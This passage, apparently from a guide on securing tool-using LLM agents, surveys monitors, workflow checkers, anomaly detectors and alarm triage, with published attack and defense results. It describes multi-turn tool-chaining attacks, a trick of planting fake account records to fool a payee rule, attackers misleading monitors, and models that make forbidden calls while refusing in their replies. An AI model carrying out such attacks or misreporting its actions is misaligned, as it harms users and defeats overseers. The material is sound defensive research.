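The judge needs to see the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, requests for data the models weren't allowed to access. Sometimes a model made the forbidden call and then refused the request in its final reply. This happened 219 times even when the prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized.

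Rereading the full history before every call makes the total amount of reading grow with the square of the number of calls. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, use a short running summary instead. Before each call, a small model adds any security-relevant facts to the summary, such as "the recipient works for another company", and then approves or rejects the call. The summary might omit a fact that becomes important ten calls later, so they trained the model to write summaries that also improve its later decisions.

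### Following an approved workflow

Some tasks have an approved procedure, which gives the checking model something more definite to compare the agent with. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, turn a written policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition that must hold before the agent goes on. For outside pay reports, part of the graph might be:

```
check that the recipient is an approved adviser
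  -> calculate averages
  -> get the user's approval
  -> send the email
```

Whenever the user sends a message, a separate model starts from the saved position and moves past each step whose condition holds. It stops at the first unmet step and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. Dana's choices count as soon as she states them, but facts need confirmation from a tool result, so her claim that Kim is an approved adviser isn't enough. If the agent tries to send the email too early, PolicyGuide removes the call and returns an explanation of what is missing.

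PolicyGuide removes only the first such call after each user message. If the agent immediately repeats the call, it goes through, so the system guides the agent but doesn't guarantee compliance.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on simulated customer service with GPT-5.4. It raised the average share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where the order of steps matters most. The share there rose from 19% to 61%. In 20 airline tasks where users lied to get prohibited changes, they succeeded in 8.7% of runs with PolicyGuide and 20.0% without it.

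A separate checker seems important. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the agent completed 67.5% of the tasks in all four attempts with PolicyGuide, but only 32.5% when it had the same graph in its own prompt and no checker. The method is less useful for open-ended requests like Dana's, since few companies have an approved procedure for comparing pay with the market.

### Comparing an agent with its usual behavior

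Statistical detectors learn what is normal from logs. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, most systems divide the log into sessions, convert each session into a form a program can compare, and compute an anomaly score.

A simple score for a session adds up how surprising each call is given the one before it. Suppose that after `hr-assistant` reads a file, its next call is `summarize` 90% of the time, `fetch_url` 9% and `delete_file` 0.1%. If a call with probability p scores −log₂ p, these calls score 0.15, 3.5 and 10. A session with a high total raises an alarm.

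*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch, a more elaborate detector that uses the same kind of evidence. ChainWatch applies a hidden Markov model to MCP calls to infer which of six stages an attack has reached. A hidden Markov model is a statistical method for inferring something unobserved from a sequence of observations.

This approach can miss harmful behavior that looks ordinary. If the agent emails a pay report to Kim every month, a report with individual salaries produces the same sequence of calls as one with averages. Only a detector that also examines the contents could tell the two reports apart. The approach can also flag harmless work that looks unusual, especially after the company changes the agent's model or gives it a new task.

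### STAC's defense tests

Li and colleagues, whose STAC attack destroyed the patent application, tested whether agents could recognize such sequences themselves. They built 483 cases in simulated settings such as banking and office work. In each, after several harmless-looking requests, the attacker had up to three turns to get the agent to take the harmful final step. Across eight models, the attacks succeeded in an average of 91.2% of cases by the third turn.

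The main defense tests used GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Instruction added to the agent's prompt | Attack success, first turn | Attack success, third turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Summarize what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow guidance learned from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Two general safety prompts barely changed the results. The instruction to weigh harms and benefits worked best at first but lost most of its effect as the attacker adapted to the agent's responses. The learned guidance stayed effective longer, though it came from attacks in the same simulated environments and might help less elsewhere.

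The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and each result comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded. The histories were partly synthetic, because Li and colleagues wrote the earlier steps into the conversation instead of having the tested agent perform them. On 390 of the cases, removing that history lowered attack success from 95.1% to 72.8%. Attack success was only 35.5% in a test with real MCP tools, where the attacker had to discover what data was there.

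All the defenses were in the agent's own prompt, so the model that the attacker was steering also had to detect the attack. Cartagena and Teixeira found that prompt wording alone shifted the rate at which models avoided forbidden calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Li and colleagues didn't test monitors that inspect audit logs or compare the state of the data before and after a call.

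### Newer models and separate monitors

Newer models remain vulnerable to these attacks. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 644 cases covering five kinds of long attack. Attacks that chained harmless-looking tool calls succeeded in 73.3–96.3% of cases, depending on the model. A safety reminder in the prompt reduced this to 57.9–82.4%. Llama Guard, a separate model that checks the user's messages, reduced it to 46.7–66.5%.

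In AgentLAB's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt to add a malicious task through outside content, but 73.3% of the tool-chaining attacks on it succeeded. A model that resists prompt injection may therefore still be vulnerable to a dishonest user. AgentLAB gave attackers up to 20 turns for tool chaining, so its figures aren't directly comparable with STAC's.

Wang and colleagues report much better results for a separate monitor. They used STAC attacks on an agent running GPT-5.1, with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as the monitor:

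| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, reads full history | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Trained, reads full history | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Untrained, keeps a summary | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, keeps a summary | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained monitor with a summary stopped every attack only because it rejected everything. When attackers knew the trained monitor's design and prompts and tried to mislead it, their success rose only from 8.3% to 12.5%. But the test was small. The percentages are consistent with only 24 attacks, in which case the rise is one extra successful attack. Training used 70 of the 88 ordinary tasks, leaving 18 for testing, but the 79.2% in the table isn't a possible result for 18 tasks. The training and test tasks also came from the same benchmark.

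*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed all 483 STAC chains through an independent monitor with five general rules, such as requiring approval before a deletion. The monitor flagged the harmful step in 71.8% of chains but gave an earlier warning in only 57 chains. STAC has no harmless chains, so the paper measured false alarms on AgentDojo, where the rules flagged 29.3% of ordinary runs. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged almost any action of a risky type.

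### Why most alarms are false

Even a far more accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 chains a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful chains and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

```
real alarms   =  0.95 × 10       =     9.5
false alarms  =  0.01 × 99,990   =   999.9
share real    =  9.5 / 1,009.4   =  0.94%
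```

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 of all its alarms are real. Catching every harmful chain would raise the share of real alarms to only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless chain in 10,500.

Published monitors are far from that. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) sets its monitors to flag 5% of harmless activity, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day here. The trained monitor from Wang and colleagues apparently disrupted one ordinary task in 18, which would be more than 5,500 a day here.

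Small tests can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough either. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless chains, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,500 would therefore take more than 31,000 harmless chains without a false alarm. A company's own logs contain that many, but few benchmarks do.

### Blocking, holding or reviewing later

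If the gateway blocks every chain the detector flags, it interrupts about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day to stop nine or ten attacks. Holding the flagged chains for approval isn't much better, because at five minutes each they would take 84 hours a day to review, which is more than ten people working full time. Reviewers are also likely to develop approval fatigue, since they would see a hundred false alarms for every real one.

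As with other approvals, the company can limit holds to chains that are about to do something irreversible. Suppose 2,000 chains a day include such a step, and eight of the ten harmful chains are among them. With the same error rates, the detector raises about 20 false alarms and 7.6 real ones, so more than a quarter of the alarms are real. One person could review them in a few hours. Automatic blocking is better left to written rules, or to cases where a rule also flags the chain the detector flagged.

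Cost is another reason to check only some chains with a language model. Kang and colleagues put PolicyGuide's fees at about $0.40 per conversation, which would be about $40,000 a day for 100,000 chains if each chain were one conversation. A cheap statistical detector could choose which chains the model checks, but any attacks the detector missed would never reach the model.

The remaining alarms can go to later review. That review can stop someone who is copying records over several days, especially if investigators group alarms by user and agent, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. Investigators also still have to find the harmful step, and the first alarm may not point to it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks split into smaller ones, and the better monitors raised their first alarm in the right part of the sequence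 in only 33–50% of harmful cases. Monitors also flagged agents that had refused a harmful request. Such an alarm may identify a user worth investigating, but it is no reason to block the agent.

Investigators also need complete logs. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including the time, the approval, the source of the data, and the state before and after the call. The gateway's audit record already covers many of these, but not the state of the data.

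### Turning alarms into rules and revoked credentials

When a reviewer confirms an attack, the company should revoke the credentials involved. Revoking credentials automatically for every alarm would cut off about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day, and an attacker could trigger alarms on purpose to disable an agent. Pausing the task and refusing to renew its tokens does less damage when an alarm is unconfirmed.

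*S³* (2026) describes AIR, an incident-response system that checks the state of the environment after a tool call. When its written rules detect an incident, AIR contains the damage and tries to repair it.

The company should then write a rule against the harm, so that stopping it next time doesn't depend on the detector. Running the rule on old logs shows how many legitimate tasks it would have stopped. In a banking test by Kekatos and colleagues, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44% of ordinary runs. Flagging only transfers to payees who weren't in earlier account data caught 70.0% of those attacks and flagged 24% of ordinary runs.

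An attacker could get around that narrower rule by planting a line of text that looked like an account record. This made the monitor treat the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting payees only from the results of lookups the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule still caught as many of the original attacks.

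Confirmed attacks can also improve the detector. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes TrajGuard, which gives its judging models a memory of earlier test attacks. The models use this memory as background when scoring new content and proposed calls, so an attack doesn't have to match an old one exactly to be detected.

Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls at about the same rate whether or not the system blocked them, so a company shouldn't expect blocking to discourage the agent and needs to keep the rule in place. The company should also remove confirmed attacks from the logs used to train a statistical detector. Otherwise, an attack repeated often enough will count as part of the agent's usual behavior.
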